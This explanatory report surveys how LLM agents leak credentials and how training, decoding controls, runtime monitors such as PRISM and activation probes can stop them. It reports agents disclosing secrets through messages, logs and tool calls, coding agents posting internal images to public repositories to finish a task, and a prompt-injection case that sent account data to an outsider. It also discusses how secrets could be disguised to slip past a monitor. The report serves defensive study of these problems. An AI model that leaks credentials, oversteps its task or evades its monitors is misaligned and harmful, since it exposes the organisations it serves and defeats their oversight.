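# Combining training, decoding controls and runtime monitoring to stop LLM agents leaking secrets

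## How LLM agents leak secrets, and where a defence can act

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network that generates text, decides what to do next and calls other software to do it. Examples include coding assistants that repair websites and customer-service systems that look up orders and issue refunds. This work requires access to confidential information. For example, an agent that repairs a web service may have to read its passwords, and one that books a flight needs a passport number. In this report, a *secret* is a value that the agent may hold or use but must not disclose to a given recipient. A *leak* occurs when a secret, or information that reveals it, is passed to a recipient who should not have it.

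Agents can leak secrets without an attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested three unnamed large models on twelve routine office jobs in which nobody was trying to steal anything. No model did every job both correctly and safely. In one job, the agent had to copy build settings from a private code repository into a public template, and the private files contained deployment tokens and server keys. Two of the three models met every criterion for correct work on this job, but no model met all the criteria for safe handling in more than one run in ten.

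### From context to token

*Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of threats to agents, divides an agent into an input module, a decision module that holds the LLM, an output module, and the outside things it works with, such as tools, memory and other agents. A tool is any function that the model can trigger by writing a request in the right format, for example to open a file or send an email. Memory is text that the agent stores and can retrieve later, sometimes in another session. The agents that Baek and colleagues tested ran in a common loop called ReAct, in which the model writes some reasoning, calls a tool, receives the result and reasons again until the job is done or the run hits a limit.

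The *context* is all the text the model can read when it writes its next piece of text. It includes the operator's instructions, the user's request, and every file and tool result so far. A password read from a file becomes part of this text, alongside everything else.

The model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, the logit $z_i$, and a formula known as softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

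$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The result is the *next-token distribution*. For a toy vocabulary of four tokens with logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. Software then picks one token, either by always taking the most probable (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature divides the logits before the formula applies, so a temperature of 0.5 raises the top token's probability from 0.83 to 0.98. The chosen token joins the context and the calculation repeats. A long key takes many steps to write, which gives a defence many chances to intervene.

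*Normalised entropy* measures how uncertain the distribution is, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens it is

$$H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln V}$$

The toy distribution scores 0.43. Four tokens at 0.25 each would score 1, and a distribution with all its weight on one token would score 0. A model that is copying a string from its context usually puts nearly all the probability on one token at each step, whereas it spreads the probability over several tokens when it composes a new sentence. Low entropy is only a hint of copying, because entropy is just as low halfway through a stock phrase.

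### Secrets in the weights and secrets in the context

Gan and colleagues point out that an LLM's output depends on both the model and its input, and they sort threats accordingly. Secrets can be divided the same way. Some are in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that saw a phone number or a key in its training data may memorise it and reproduce it for a stranger. Other secrets are in the context because the agent read them while doing its task.

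Memorised secrets and secrets that the agent reads while working call for different remedies. For memorised secrets, a developer can clean the training data or try to make the model forget them. Neither helps with a key that the company running the agent created last week, because the training data never contained it. But the company often knows the key's exact value, so it can search the output for it or keep the model from reading it at all. Training can still instil a habit of not passing credentials on. Preventing leaks is also complicated by the fact that the agent may have a good reason to use the key, which is rarely true of memorised secrets.

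### One key and its routes out

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its payment service keeps failing. The agent lists the project's files and opens `.env.production`, which holds the live system's settings. It finds the fault, a wrong database address. The same file contains the key to the company's account with a payment provider. The agent doesn't need the key for the repair, but the key is in its context from then on.

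Something similar happened in the autumn of 2026, when a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file collected the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords, according to *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026). Reading too much seems to be common among agents. *PrivacyPeek*, a benchmark of 1,182 cases, audits what agents take in before they disclose anything, on the grounds that they often acquire more sensitive information than their task needs.

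The payment key can now leak by several routes. The agent may quote it in its final answer when summarising the settings it checked. It may include the key in a tool argument, such as code, a shell command or a web request. If it hands the testing to a second agent, its message may include the whole file. It may save the file's contents to memory for later use. Many systems also display or store the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which may contain the key.

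Logs are a difficult case because they can record what the agent read as well as what it wrote, so the key can escape without the model repeating it. The security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in local settings files that developers using the coding agent Claude Code had published by accident, and another 1,160 in shared settings, version histories and chat transcripts, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). According to the blogger Foma (2026), an intruder who breached the coding company Cursor copied a store of old agent traces, found credentials in a small number of them, and used those to reach Cursor's internal systems.

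### How much leaks inside the system

Most audits look at the final answer. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) introduces a benchmark to find what they miss, recording seven channels: final answers, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs and saved files. Its 1,000 scenarios cover healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a vault of sensitive fields, typically 29, and a list of those that two experts agreed the task required, typically three. Any other field that appears in a channel, word for word or in recognisable paraphrase, counts as a leak. Five models ran every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator delegates to a worker, producing 4,979 usable traces.

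The single agents leaked in their final answers in 43.2% of traces. The pairs did so in only 27.2%, possibly because the coordinator received a more structured prompt. But the pairs also leaked through messages between the two agents in 68.8% of traces and through shared memory in 46.7%. They leaked through at least one of the three channels in 68.9% of traces.

| Model | Final answer leaked | Messages between agents leaked | Answer clean, internal channel leaked |
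|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

An audit of the final answer would have missed about 60% of the traces that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues write that audits of the output miss 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all traces, including those with no leak.

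In a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases. Leaks through logs were more common because logs also captured the models' reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked through tool inputs in 74% of scenarios and through logs in 85%.

A worker agent that receives a patient's full history has received more than it should, but nobody outside the hospital has seen it yet. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly measure this kind of over-sharing, which breaks data-minimisation rules and makes a later breach more likely. Whether it should concern a company depends on who can read its logs and how far it trusts each agent, and the Cursor case is a reason for concern. The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, and the benchmark tried only one arrangement of two agents, so the exact percentages should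 not be applied to current systems.

Agents seem to over-share in messages to each other even when nobody is attacking them. In the paper's main run, these messages leaked in 69.3% of traces from scenarios without an attacker and 66.3% of those with a strong attacker. In a side test of four agent frameworks, also without an attacker, they leaked only 28% to 35% of the time. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the main run's higher rate to its attack scenarios, but the rate was no lower without an attacker, so the difference probably comes from the choice of scenarios and cannot come from the attacks.

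On a set of harder scenarios without attackers in the same benchmark, a filter on the final answer cut leaks in that answer from 48% to 1% but left the internal leak rate unchanged at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a prototype that also masked disallowed fields in messages and memory. Over 120 scenarios, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly in tasks where the agents had a legitimate need to share information.

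### Accidents and attacks

In September 2026, the firm Glow Labs reported that coding agents had posted more than 13,000 internal images to public pages on the code-hosting site GitHub, affecting over 300 organisations. Some of the images showed customer billing records. Markovic (2026) explains in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that developers had asked the agents to show that a visual fix worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for code reviews only through a browser, and the agents worked from the command line, so some of them completed the task by putting the images in public repositories, without anyone having tricked them into it.

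In *prompt injection*, by contrast, someone hides hostile instructions in content that the agent will read. The same month, researchers at Zenity Labs disclosed that instructions planted in a customer record could make agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform send account data to an outsider. Salesforce had fixed the flaw on 18 August, and *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) mentions no victims.

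Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the weakness arises because an LLM receives its context as a single stream and cannot reliably tell its operator's instructions from those in a web page. Willison argues that theft becomes easy when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The agent debugging the payment service already has access to private data, and it gains the other two once it can read bug reports from the public and make web requests.

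We can infer little about how well a defence stops attacks from how well it stops accidental leaks, or the reverse. Willison scorns products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep rephrasing until something gets through. With accidental leaks, nobody is searching for a way past the detector, so catching 95% of them removes most of the harm.

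### Where a defence can act

The payment key passes several points between the model's training and the moment it leaves the system, and a defence can act at each:

1. During training, a developer can change the model's weights so that it is less likely to repeat credentials.
2. Before the model reads the file, isolation can swap the key for a placeholder that only the tool layer can resolve.
3. As the software picks each token, a decoding-time control can alter the distribution. A soft constraint lowers the probability of the key's next token, and a hard constraint sets it to zero.
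4. While the text is appearing, a generation-time monitor such as PRISM, the subject of the next section, can score it and mask or stop it before the key is complete.
5. When the model has written a tool call or a message, ordinary software can inspect the contents and the recipient before anything goes out. The AgentLeak prototype worked here.

These defences can be compared on several measures. The *leak rate* is the share of tasks in which at least one secret reaches the output. It is hard to interpret without knowing which channels count as output, because the same AgentLeak runs give 27.2% or 68.9% depending on that choice. *Recall* is the share of real leaks that a detector catches. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless outputs that a defence wrongly flags or changes.

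AgentLeak's own detector shows how the last two pull against each other. On 1,000 test segments, a search for known marker strings raised no false alarms and caught 8% of leaks. Adding patterns for things like card numbers brought recall to 18%. With an LLM judging paraphrases as well, recall reached 93.4%, at a false positive rate of 4.8%. (Pattern search ought to do better on API keys than on medical histories, since a paraphrased key is of no use to a thief.)

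The 4.8% false-positive rate comes from a test in which roughly half the segments contained leaks. If only one output in a hundred contained a leak, then among 10,000 outputs the detector would catch 93 of the 100 leaks and raise about 475 false alarms, so about five in six alarms would be false.

*Utility* is how much of its intended work the agent still does, usually measured as the share of tasks it completes. It has to be reported alongside the leak rate, because an agent that crashes before it opens `.env.production` leaks nothing. To account for this, Baek and colleagues marked a safety criterion "not applicable" whenever the agent never reached the risky step. Between 15% and 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute running the test.

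## The case for monitoring text as it is generated

Most tools for catching leaked credentials scan finished text. TruffleHog and detect-secrets, for example, which programmers use to find keys in source code, search for strings that look like passwords. When several agents work together, this can be too late, because one agent may have passed a key to another and written it to a log before a scanner checks the final answer. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *PRISM*, propose a monitor that scores each token as the model writes it, and masks or stops the output before the key is complete.

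### How the risk grows with each agent

Their argument starts from a chain of $K$ agents that share one growing context. Each agent appends its output, and every later agent reads all of it. Suppose a secret enters the context at agent $i$, and let $p_j$ be the probability that a later agent $j$ repeats it. If the agents' slips are independent, the chance that none of them repeats the secret is the product of the terms $1-p_j$, so the chance that at least one does is

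$$P_{\text{leak}} = 1 - \prod_{j=i+1}^{K} (1 - p_j)$$

Now suppose that every later agent repeats the secret with probability at least $d$. None of the $K-i$ factors can then exceed $1-d$, which gives

$$P_{\text{leak}} \geq 1 - (1-d)^{K-i}$$

With $d = 0.1$ and three downstream agents, this is $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$, so a 10% risk per agent becomes a 27% risk for the chain. With ten downstream agents, the risk would be 65%.

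Tapwal and colleagues call this propagation amplification. The 27% figure assumes that the three agents leak independently, and the risk is lower if they tend to leak on the same tasks. If they always did, the risk for the chain would be 10%. Tapwal and colleagues describe the independence assumption as conservative, because an agent that repeats the key puts another copy in the context and makes further repetition more likely. This doesn't make the assumption conservative, because the extra copies appear only after the first leak, and the formula only counts whether there is at least one. Still, adding an agent can't reduce the chance that at least one repeats the key. When the researchers lengthened their pipeline from one agent to four, the leak rate rose at each step.

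The formula is a good reason to check every message between agents, but less clearly a reason to check every token, because a system can hold each message until it is finished and scan it before delivery. Token-level checks have a clear advantage where text is sent as the model writes it, as in most chat interfaces, or where logs record unfinished outputs.

### From features to a halt

At each step PRISM computes 16 features of the text so far and of the next-token distribution. Tapwal and colleagues fitted a weight to each by logistic regression, a standard method for turning several measurements into one probability. Eight features received positive weights:

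| Feature | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier pattern | Text in the format of a structured identifier | 0.883 |
| Divergence | Concentration of probability on a few tokens | 0.778 |
| Low entropy | Certainty about the next token | 0.554 |
| Tool usage | Whether the agent has called an external tool | 0.274 |
| Unsafe tokens | Total probability of credential-like tokens | 0.237 |
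| Repetition | Whether a token recurs within a few steps | 0.210 |
| Trajectory trend | Share of steps at which the risk score rose | 0.188 |
| Credential style | Key-like formats and related keywords | 0.158 |

One other feature got a small negative weight and seven got zero. The seven include overlap between the output and its source material, the most direct sign of copying on the list. Tapwal and colleagues attribute the zeros to limited variety in the training data and keep the features in case they help elsewhere.

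Divergence and low entropy measure nearly the same thing. Divergence is the average of two quantities: one minus the normalised entropy, and the combined probability of the three most likely tokens. The four-token distribution from the previous section, with an entropy of 0.43, has a divergence of 0.78.

PRISM multiplies the features $\mathbf{f}_t$ by their weights $\mathbf{w}$, adds a constant $b = -2.195$, and squeezes the result into a risk score between 0 and 1:

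$$r_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f}_t + b)}}$$

The training procedure rescales each feature so that 0 is its average and 1 is one standard deviation above that. Text that is average on every feature therefore scores 0.10. Text that is one standard deviation above average on the top three features and average on the rest scores about 0.50, and at 1.2 standard deviations above average on those three it scores 0.61.

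What happens next depends on two thresholds. Below 0.30, the token passes. From 0.30 up to 0.60, PRISM replaces it with a fixed placeholder, so that later agents can see that something was there. At 0.60 or above, PRISM writes a redaction mark and halts the output. Each agent has its own monitor, which acts before the text enters the shared context. (A final audit for hashed fragments of known secrets added no detections in the tests.)

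The training data came from 195 tasks in a simulated healthcare company, and the main benchmark used a simulated payment company with entirely different secrets, which is a sensible precaution against memorising particular keys. The held-out test set was small, though, and possibly smaller than stated. Tapwal and colleagues report one missed leak, no false alarms and 95.7% accuracy on 59 outputs, but one error in 59 would give 98.3%. The reported accuracy fits one error in 23 outputs.

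### Results on 2,000 tasks

In the main benchmark, four small open models worked in sequence. Llama 3.1 8B planned, Gemma 2 9B looked things up, Qwen 2.5 7B wrote code, and Mistral 7B executed it and wrote the answer. The company's files held 40 secrets. Tasks ranged from ordinary configuration reviews to open attempts to extract the secrets. A task counted as a leak if the final output contained any secret word for word.

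With no defence, agents leaked secrets in 71.2% of tasks. Pressure in the prompt made little difference, with leaks in 70.4% of low-pressure tasks and 73.5% of high-pressure ones. This is consistent with the view that agents leak secrets in the normal course of work.

| Defence | Tasks that leaked | Reported recall | Leaking tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | – | – |
| Presidio | 65.8% | 0.054 | 8% |
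| TruffleHog | 64.2% | 0.070 | 10% |
| Basic rules | 63.1% | 0.081 | 11% |
| LLM judge | 63.1% | 0.081 | 11% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 49.3% | 0.280 | 31% |
| detect-secrets | 43.3% | 0.279 | 39% |
| Gradient-boosted classifier | 19.2% | 0.520 | 73% |
| Span Tagger | 15.0% | 0.562 | 79% |
| PRISM | 0.0% | 0.712 | 100% |

The last column is calculated from the leak rates. It differs from the reported recall, which seems to use the wrong denominator. For every defence except the prompt instructions, the reported figure equals the fall in the leak rate as a share of all tasks, including the 28.8% that never leaked. For example, Span Tagger, a model trained to label sensitive stretches of text, cut the leak rate from 71.2% to 15.0%, and its reported recall matches that 56.2-point fall. No defence could score above 0.712 on this measure. Tapwal and colleagues offer two other explanations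 for PRISM's score. One is that the hashed audit caught the remaining leaks, but they also report that the audit caught nothing extra. The reported recall makes PRISM look worse than it was, since it stopped the leak in every task that would otherwise have leaked, while Span Tagger did so in about four in five.

Without a defence, 83.2% of the debugging tasks, the category closest to the payment example, resulted in a leak. Span Tagger and PRISM both reduced that to zero.

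The comparison omits an obvious alternative, a plain search of the final output for the 40 known secret strings. This would catch every leak by definition, because the benchmark counts a leak only when one of those strings appears in that output. A company often knows the values of its own keys and could run such a search. The benchmark instead shows that PRISM outperforms filters that flag text resembling a secret, run in their default settings. That result is useful for secrets that nobody has registered, such as a password in a forgotten file, but it doesn't establish that a defence needs to monitor text as it is generated.

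### What the monitor did to harmless outputs

Tapwal and colleagues define utility as the share of tasks whose output passes through unmodified, and they report 89.3% for PRISM. This can't be right as stated, because it implies that PRISM modified only 214 outputs (10.7%), while 1,424 tasks leaked without a defence. It also conflicts with the breakdown by risk score, in which 67.9% of tasks reached the halting zone and another 9.2% the masking zone, leaving 22.9% untouched. Perhaps the 89.3% measures something else, such as how much of the text survived.

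The claim of zero false positives has a similar problem. Among the 576 tasks that did not leak, 30.8% scored between 0.65 and 0.75. Tapwal and colleagues say that PRISM sanitises these outputs without fully halting them, but the published rule halts anything at 0.60 or above. Masking part of a harmless output is also a false positive. If the scores are accurate, PRISM interfered with at least 177 harmless outputs, a false positive rate of about 31%.

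The zero in the leak column is also somewhat doubtful. The halting zone held 1,359 tasks, of which those 177 were harmless, so at most 1,182 were leaking tasks. Even if all 184 tasks in the masking zone were leaking tasks, at least 58 others must have scored below 0.30, where PRISM lets everything through. Model outputs vary from run to run, so these tasks may not have leaked the second time. In that case, PRISM is credited with preventing leaks when it did not intervene.

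PRISM probably stops most leaks on this benchmark. It is much harder to say how much work it spoils, which a company choosing a monitor would need to know.

Monitors that judge unfinished text are known to raise false alarms. Several already exist for harmful content, and *NExT-Guard* (2026) lists Qwen3Guard-Stream among them. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes both their needless refusals and their missed attacks to their lack of access to later tokens. As a compromise, *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking each completed sentence while the model continues writing, and releasing only the sentences that pass. For credentials, this would usually allow the monitor to check the whole key before any of it was released.

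Speed is less of a worry. PRISM's scoring took an average of 5.5 milliseconds per task, against 19.9 for Span Tagger. Tapwal and colleagues also say PRISM was over 300,000 times faster than an LLM judge, which reportedly took 1,849 seconds per task. Half an hour to judge one output is hard to believe. If the unit should be milliseconds, PRISM was still about 340 times faster. They caution that the delay in a real deployment would depend on the software serving the model.

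### Do the probabilities add anything?

A monitor that used only the text would be much easier to deploy, since many commercial models don't expose their token probabilities. Tapwal and colleagues therefore tested PRISM with different groups of features switched off.

Without the features for credential-like formats, the monitor missed 4 of 26 leaking tasks. Without the features that need probabilities or other model internals, 1.4% of tasks leaked. No tasks leaked with the full monitor, and Tapwal and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of features complement each other.

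The evidence that probabilities improve detection comes from one task. The reported scores for a 200-task subset are consistent with 19 leaking tasks. The full version, which uses probabilities, caught all 19 and raised three false alarms, while the text-only version caught 18 and raised one. The text-only version had the higher overall score, which combines precision and recall. But its one miss is about 5% of the leaks, a more relevant figure than 1.4% for a company that expects its agents to handle secrets all day.

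### What low entropy can prove

Tapwal and colleagues have a theoretical reason for expecting probabilities to matter. Their theorem makes the link between copying and low entropy precise. Suppose the secret's next token has probability at least $q$, where $q$ is more than $1/V$ and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Entropy is then highest when that token has probability exactly $q$ and the rest is spread evenly over the other $V-1$ tokens. Dividing by $\ln V$ to get normalised entropy gives

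$$H \leq \frac{-q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q) + (1-q)\ln(V-1)}{\ln V}$$

For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, $\ln V$ is 10.37. At $q = 0.9$ the bound is $(0.325 + 1.037)/10.37$, or 0.131, and at $q = 0.8$ it is 0.248. Tapwal and colleagues give 0.153 and 0.254, but no single vocabulary size produces both. The error matters little, because the leaking outputs in their training data had an average entropy of 0.094, which is below all four values.

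A bigger problem is that they take this average as confirmation that the models were reproducing credentials with more than 90% fidelity. By the theorem, faithful copying implies low entropy, but the converse is false, since stock phrases also produce low entropy. Entropy can even be low when the model is uncertain of its next word. If eight words out of 32,000 each have a 12.5% probability, the normalised entropy is $\ln 8/\ln 32{,}000 = 0.20$, already under the 0.248 bound for 80% fidelity.

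Harmless outputs in the training data had an average entropy of 0.183, already below 0.254, the level at which Tapwal and colleagues say PRISM intervenes. The standard deviation was 0.14 for both harmless and leaking outputs. If the values followed a bell curve, comparing the entropy of one harmless and one leaking output would correctly identify the leak about two times in three. Noise in the choice of tokens can make entropy even less reliable.

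The drop in entropy also comes after the key has started. In the example that Tapwal and colleagues plot, the model writes the credential from about token 16 to token 30, and entropy falls below 0.254 around token 20. By then, the model has written a quarter or more of the key. The benchmark wouldn't record this partial leak because it counts only complete secrets, but someone reading a live stream might see it.

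The researchers say the theorem explains why copying tends to be detectable, but can't be used to set thresholds or guarantee detection. They also show that an attacker could keep entropy high only by making the copy less faithful and the output longer, assuming the attacker doesn't pad the text with predictable tokens or inject randomness. They leave attackers who do either for future work.

The PRISM evaluation included secrets disguised in eight ways, such as spacing out the characters or writing them in hexadecimal. PRISM still detected at least 95.9% of them, whereas detect-secrets fell from 98.6% to 4.1% when a space followed every fourth character. These results may be weaker support for watching probabilities instead of text than they appear, because PRISM's average risk score stayed between 0.749 and 0.751 under every disguise. That would make sense if the disguises were applied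 after generation, with the original probabilities left in place. A model that has to encode a key as it writes might produce quite different probabilities. The paper also lists encoded secrets as outside the scope of its evaluation.

### Alarms before any secret was read

The theorem concerns a model that is copying a secret, but in one part of the study, most first halts happened when there was no secret to copy. Tapwal and colleagues traced 25 tasks in which PRISM halted an agent. In 18 of them (72%), the first halt came at the planner, which is the first agent in the chain and never retrieved a secret. Secrets entered later, mostly through the researcher agent.

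Tapwal and colleagues see this as a strength because the planner's probabilities already indicated a risky request, and PRISM stopped the task before any agent could fetch the key. The request may have been risky, but the signal can't have been the entropy collapse that occurs when a model copies a credential, since no agent had the key yet. A more mundane explanation is that a plan for inspecting configuration files contains file names, the word "password" and neatly structured tool calls, which all look like credentials and are easy to predict.

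Halting at the planner is also likely to be correct on this benchmark, because seven in ten tasks leak. A program that halted every task there would have a leak rate of 0.0% but complete no tasks. To judge how accurate PRISM's early warnings are, we'd need to know how often it halted the planner on tasks that would have been harmless, and the stage-by-stage results don't include this. With too many false alarms, the payment service agent would refuse to open the file, even though it could fix the database address without quoting the key.

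### Reading activations instead of probabilities

If much of the warning is in the request, a monitor could judge the request directly. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, do this by looking inside the model. As an LLM processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the token in its context. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these numbers. Many probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a learned weight and add up the results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that probes often detect problems earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read text.

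NeuroFilter runs a probe on the activations at the last token of the user's prompt, before the model has written anything. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system refuses the request. NeuroFilter is meant to enforce *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately between particular people. In one test scenario, an agent with a patient's records is allowed to discuss the latest hospital visit and the policy with an insurance agent, but not the rest of the patient's history.

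On single prompts, NeuroFilter stopped every attack and flagged no harmless requests. Llama Guard, an LLM trained to spot unsafe content, also stopped every attack, but it flagged 76% of the harmless requests.

The NeuroFilter result is less impressive than it sounds. Das and Fioretto built the insurance data from about 80 prompts, half of them attacks, and paired each with 200 patient profiles to make 16,000 combinations. They put 70% of the combinations in the training set and 30% in the test set, ensuring only that no combination appeared in both. Nearly every test prompt would therefore have appeared in training with other patients' profiles, so a probe could score close to 100% by recognising the prompts.

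For longer conversations they add a measure called *activation velocity*. It is the change in activations from one turn to the next:

$$v_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$$

They train a second probe, with weights $w$, on these changes and add up its scores over the conversation. The point is to catch an attacker who edges towards a secret through questions that each look innocent. Most of the terms in the sum cancel, because each turn's activations are added once and then subtracted once. What remains is the difference between the end and the start:

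$$C_t = w \cdot (a_t - a_0)$$

Das and Fioretto acknowledge that the score depends on where the conversation has got to, not on the path it took. Velocity affects only how the probe learns its weights. In a small comparison, a probe trained on the total displacement did about as well. It missed two attacks of an unfamiliar kind, while the velocity probe missed none and raised one false alarm.

In the insurance scenario, the velocity probe caught every attack within three turns. It also detected attacks that used methods absent from its training, though this took up to seven turns with the default threshold. These results come from 80 conversations, half for training and half for testing. The results table reports that 0.05% of harmless conversations were flagged, which is impossible with 40 test conversations because a single false alarm would be at least 2.5%. The figure is probably a proportion,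 meaning 5%. On a larger and more varied set of 900 conversations, in which attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, average accuracy was 87% to 89%.

Das and Fioretto also found that a general probe for harmful requests barely beat chance at detecting privacy violations, and that the probe directions for the insurance scenario and a meeting-scheduling scenario had almost nothing in common. A company would need to train a separate probe for each setting. It would also need to retrain the probes after modifying the model, since accuracy dropped in most layers when they applied a base model's probes to its fine-tuned version. They acknowledge that the probes only detect violations of norms in the training data, and suggest using larger datasets and adding an output filter.

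The probes may not have learned anything about appropriateness. Each scenario has a single kind of recipient, so the forbidden requests differ from the permitted ones in what they ask about. Das and Fioretto got up to 98% accuracy by combining several probes that only detected which attribute a prompt mentioned. A harder test would have a doctor and an insurer ask for the same diagnosis.

### Can other models' activations be read as cheaply?

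In *I've Decided to Leak*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that a prompt's activations predict a leak. They studied attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, and counted translated or encoded versions as leaks too. They used 212 system prompts and 44 attacks, and kept some of each out of training. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random leaking case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On three open models, linear probes scored above 0.9 even when both the attack and the system prompt were new.

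Running a probe takes almost no computation. NeuroFilter added 0.06 milliseconds per turn, compared with 379 milliseconds for Llama Guard. But a probe needs software that exposes the model's activations, and common programs for serving models don't always do so. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need access to the activations. It appends a fixed sentence to the user's prompt, such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt", and measures the probability the model assigns to each word of that sentence. A tiny classifier turns those probabilities into a risk score. Because the sentence comes after the prompt, the system can discard it and reuse the computation already done for the prompt.

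The method's AUROC was at least 0.944 across 11 models and previously unseen attacks. In a deployment test on Llama 3.1 8B, it caught 96.3% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate and took 10 milliseconds. Two detectors based on model internals took 46 and 71 milliseconds in the same set-up, and each needed its own copy of the model. The operator still needs access to the input token probabilities.

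All three methods are designed to detect a hostile request, but the prompt in the payment example, "Find out why the payment service keeps failing", is innocent. A probe that classifies the user's intent should let it through. The agent reads the key several steps later, and whether it leaks the key depends on what it writes after that.

### Catching the agent just before it discloses

A probe can also run each time the agent is about to write. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tried this with pairs of agents in a simulated workplace. One agent held a secret, such as a deployment token, and was told not to share it. The other kept asking for it for up to 20 rounds, and the first agent often refused several times before giving in. Before each reply or tool call, a linear probe scored the activations at the last input token.

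On test conversations with the model Qwen3-32B, the probe flagged 31 of the 38 calls that leaked (82%). It also flagged 5.5% of calls in conversations where the agent never gave in. An LLM-based monitor with no special training read the same text and caught 26% of the leaks, with a similar false-alarm rate. The probe gave little warning before the leaking call. One call earlier, its AUROC on the development conversations was 0.75, down from 0.96, and it was barely better than chance at predicting whether a conversation would ever end in a leak.

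Two of Raghav's checks weaken the case for using activations in particular. A simple word-counting classifier trained on the same examples scored 0.96 on the test conversations, compared with 0.98 for the probe, so most of the probe's advantage over the LLM monitor came from having labelled examples. The probe also flagged nearly every disclosure that came right after the agent had read the secret, whether or not the rules allowed it. Detecting that a secret is present, or about to appear, is apparently the easier task. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026), a probe read the first digit of a PIN from a model's activations with 97.8% accuracy. Telling a forbidden disclosure from a permitted one is harder, but a monitor must be able to do it if the agent has to send a key to the payment provider.

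Small error rates also add up over a long task. Conversations in which the agent never leaked had a median of 23 scored calls, and stopping the agent at every alarm would have interrupted 59% of these conversations. When Raghav raised the threshold so that only about one in twenty harmless conversations was interrupted, the probe caught 26% of the leaking ones. Raghav suggests using the lower threshold to send individual calls for review, by a person or by a check on the drafted reply, and the higher one to shut the agent down.

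## The case for training the model to keep secrets

An agent that repairs a payment service may have to send the payment key to the payment provider, but it must not paste the same key into a support ticket. A filter that looks for keys will flag both messages. People who favour training argue that the model is best placed to tell the two apart, because it has read the user's request, the file and every tool result. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, describe every message, post and tool call as a judgement about what to share, with whom and under which conditions. They think runtime defences are useful but reduce this judgement to a filtering problem.

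Training also has practical advantages. It should work wherever the model writes, including in messages to other agents, whereas a company has to install a filter on each route out of the system. Nor does it increase the time the model takes to generate each token.

The kind of training depends on whether the secret is in the weights or in the context.

### Secrets the model has memorised

Companies often fine-tune a model by continuing its training on their own documents, and the model can then reproduce some of that material. Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025), in *CTIGuardian*, demonstrated this with reports on cyberattacks. They fine-tuned two copies of the open model Llama 2 7B, one on 5,093 records and the other on 12,945. They then removed the sensitive items from the training text and prompted the models to continue fragments of the remaining text, as an attacker with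 a sanitised copy of the reports might. An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced it exactly.

| Type of item | Leaked by first model | Leaked by second model |
|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | 13.5% | 12.2% |
| Email addresses | 13.6% | 12.9% |
| Domain names | 15.5% | 21.9% |
| Port numbers | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| Software versions | 19.4% | 20.4% |

Batan Arachchige and colleagues attribute the high figures for ports and software versions to repetition in the data. Ports are also easy to guess. A model that had never seen the reports might well produce port 80, and the paper gives no results for such a model. The email addresses are better evidence of memorisation, although there may have been few of them. The first model's unrounded figure, 13.64%, matches 3 addresses out of 22.

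*Differential privacy* addresses memorisation by limiting how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

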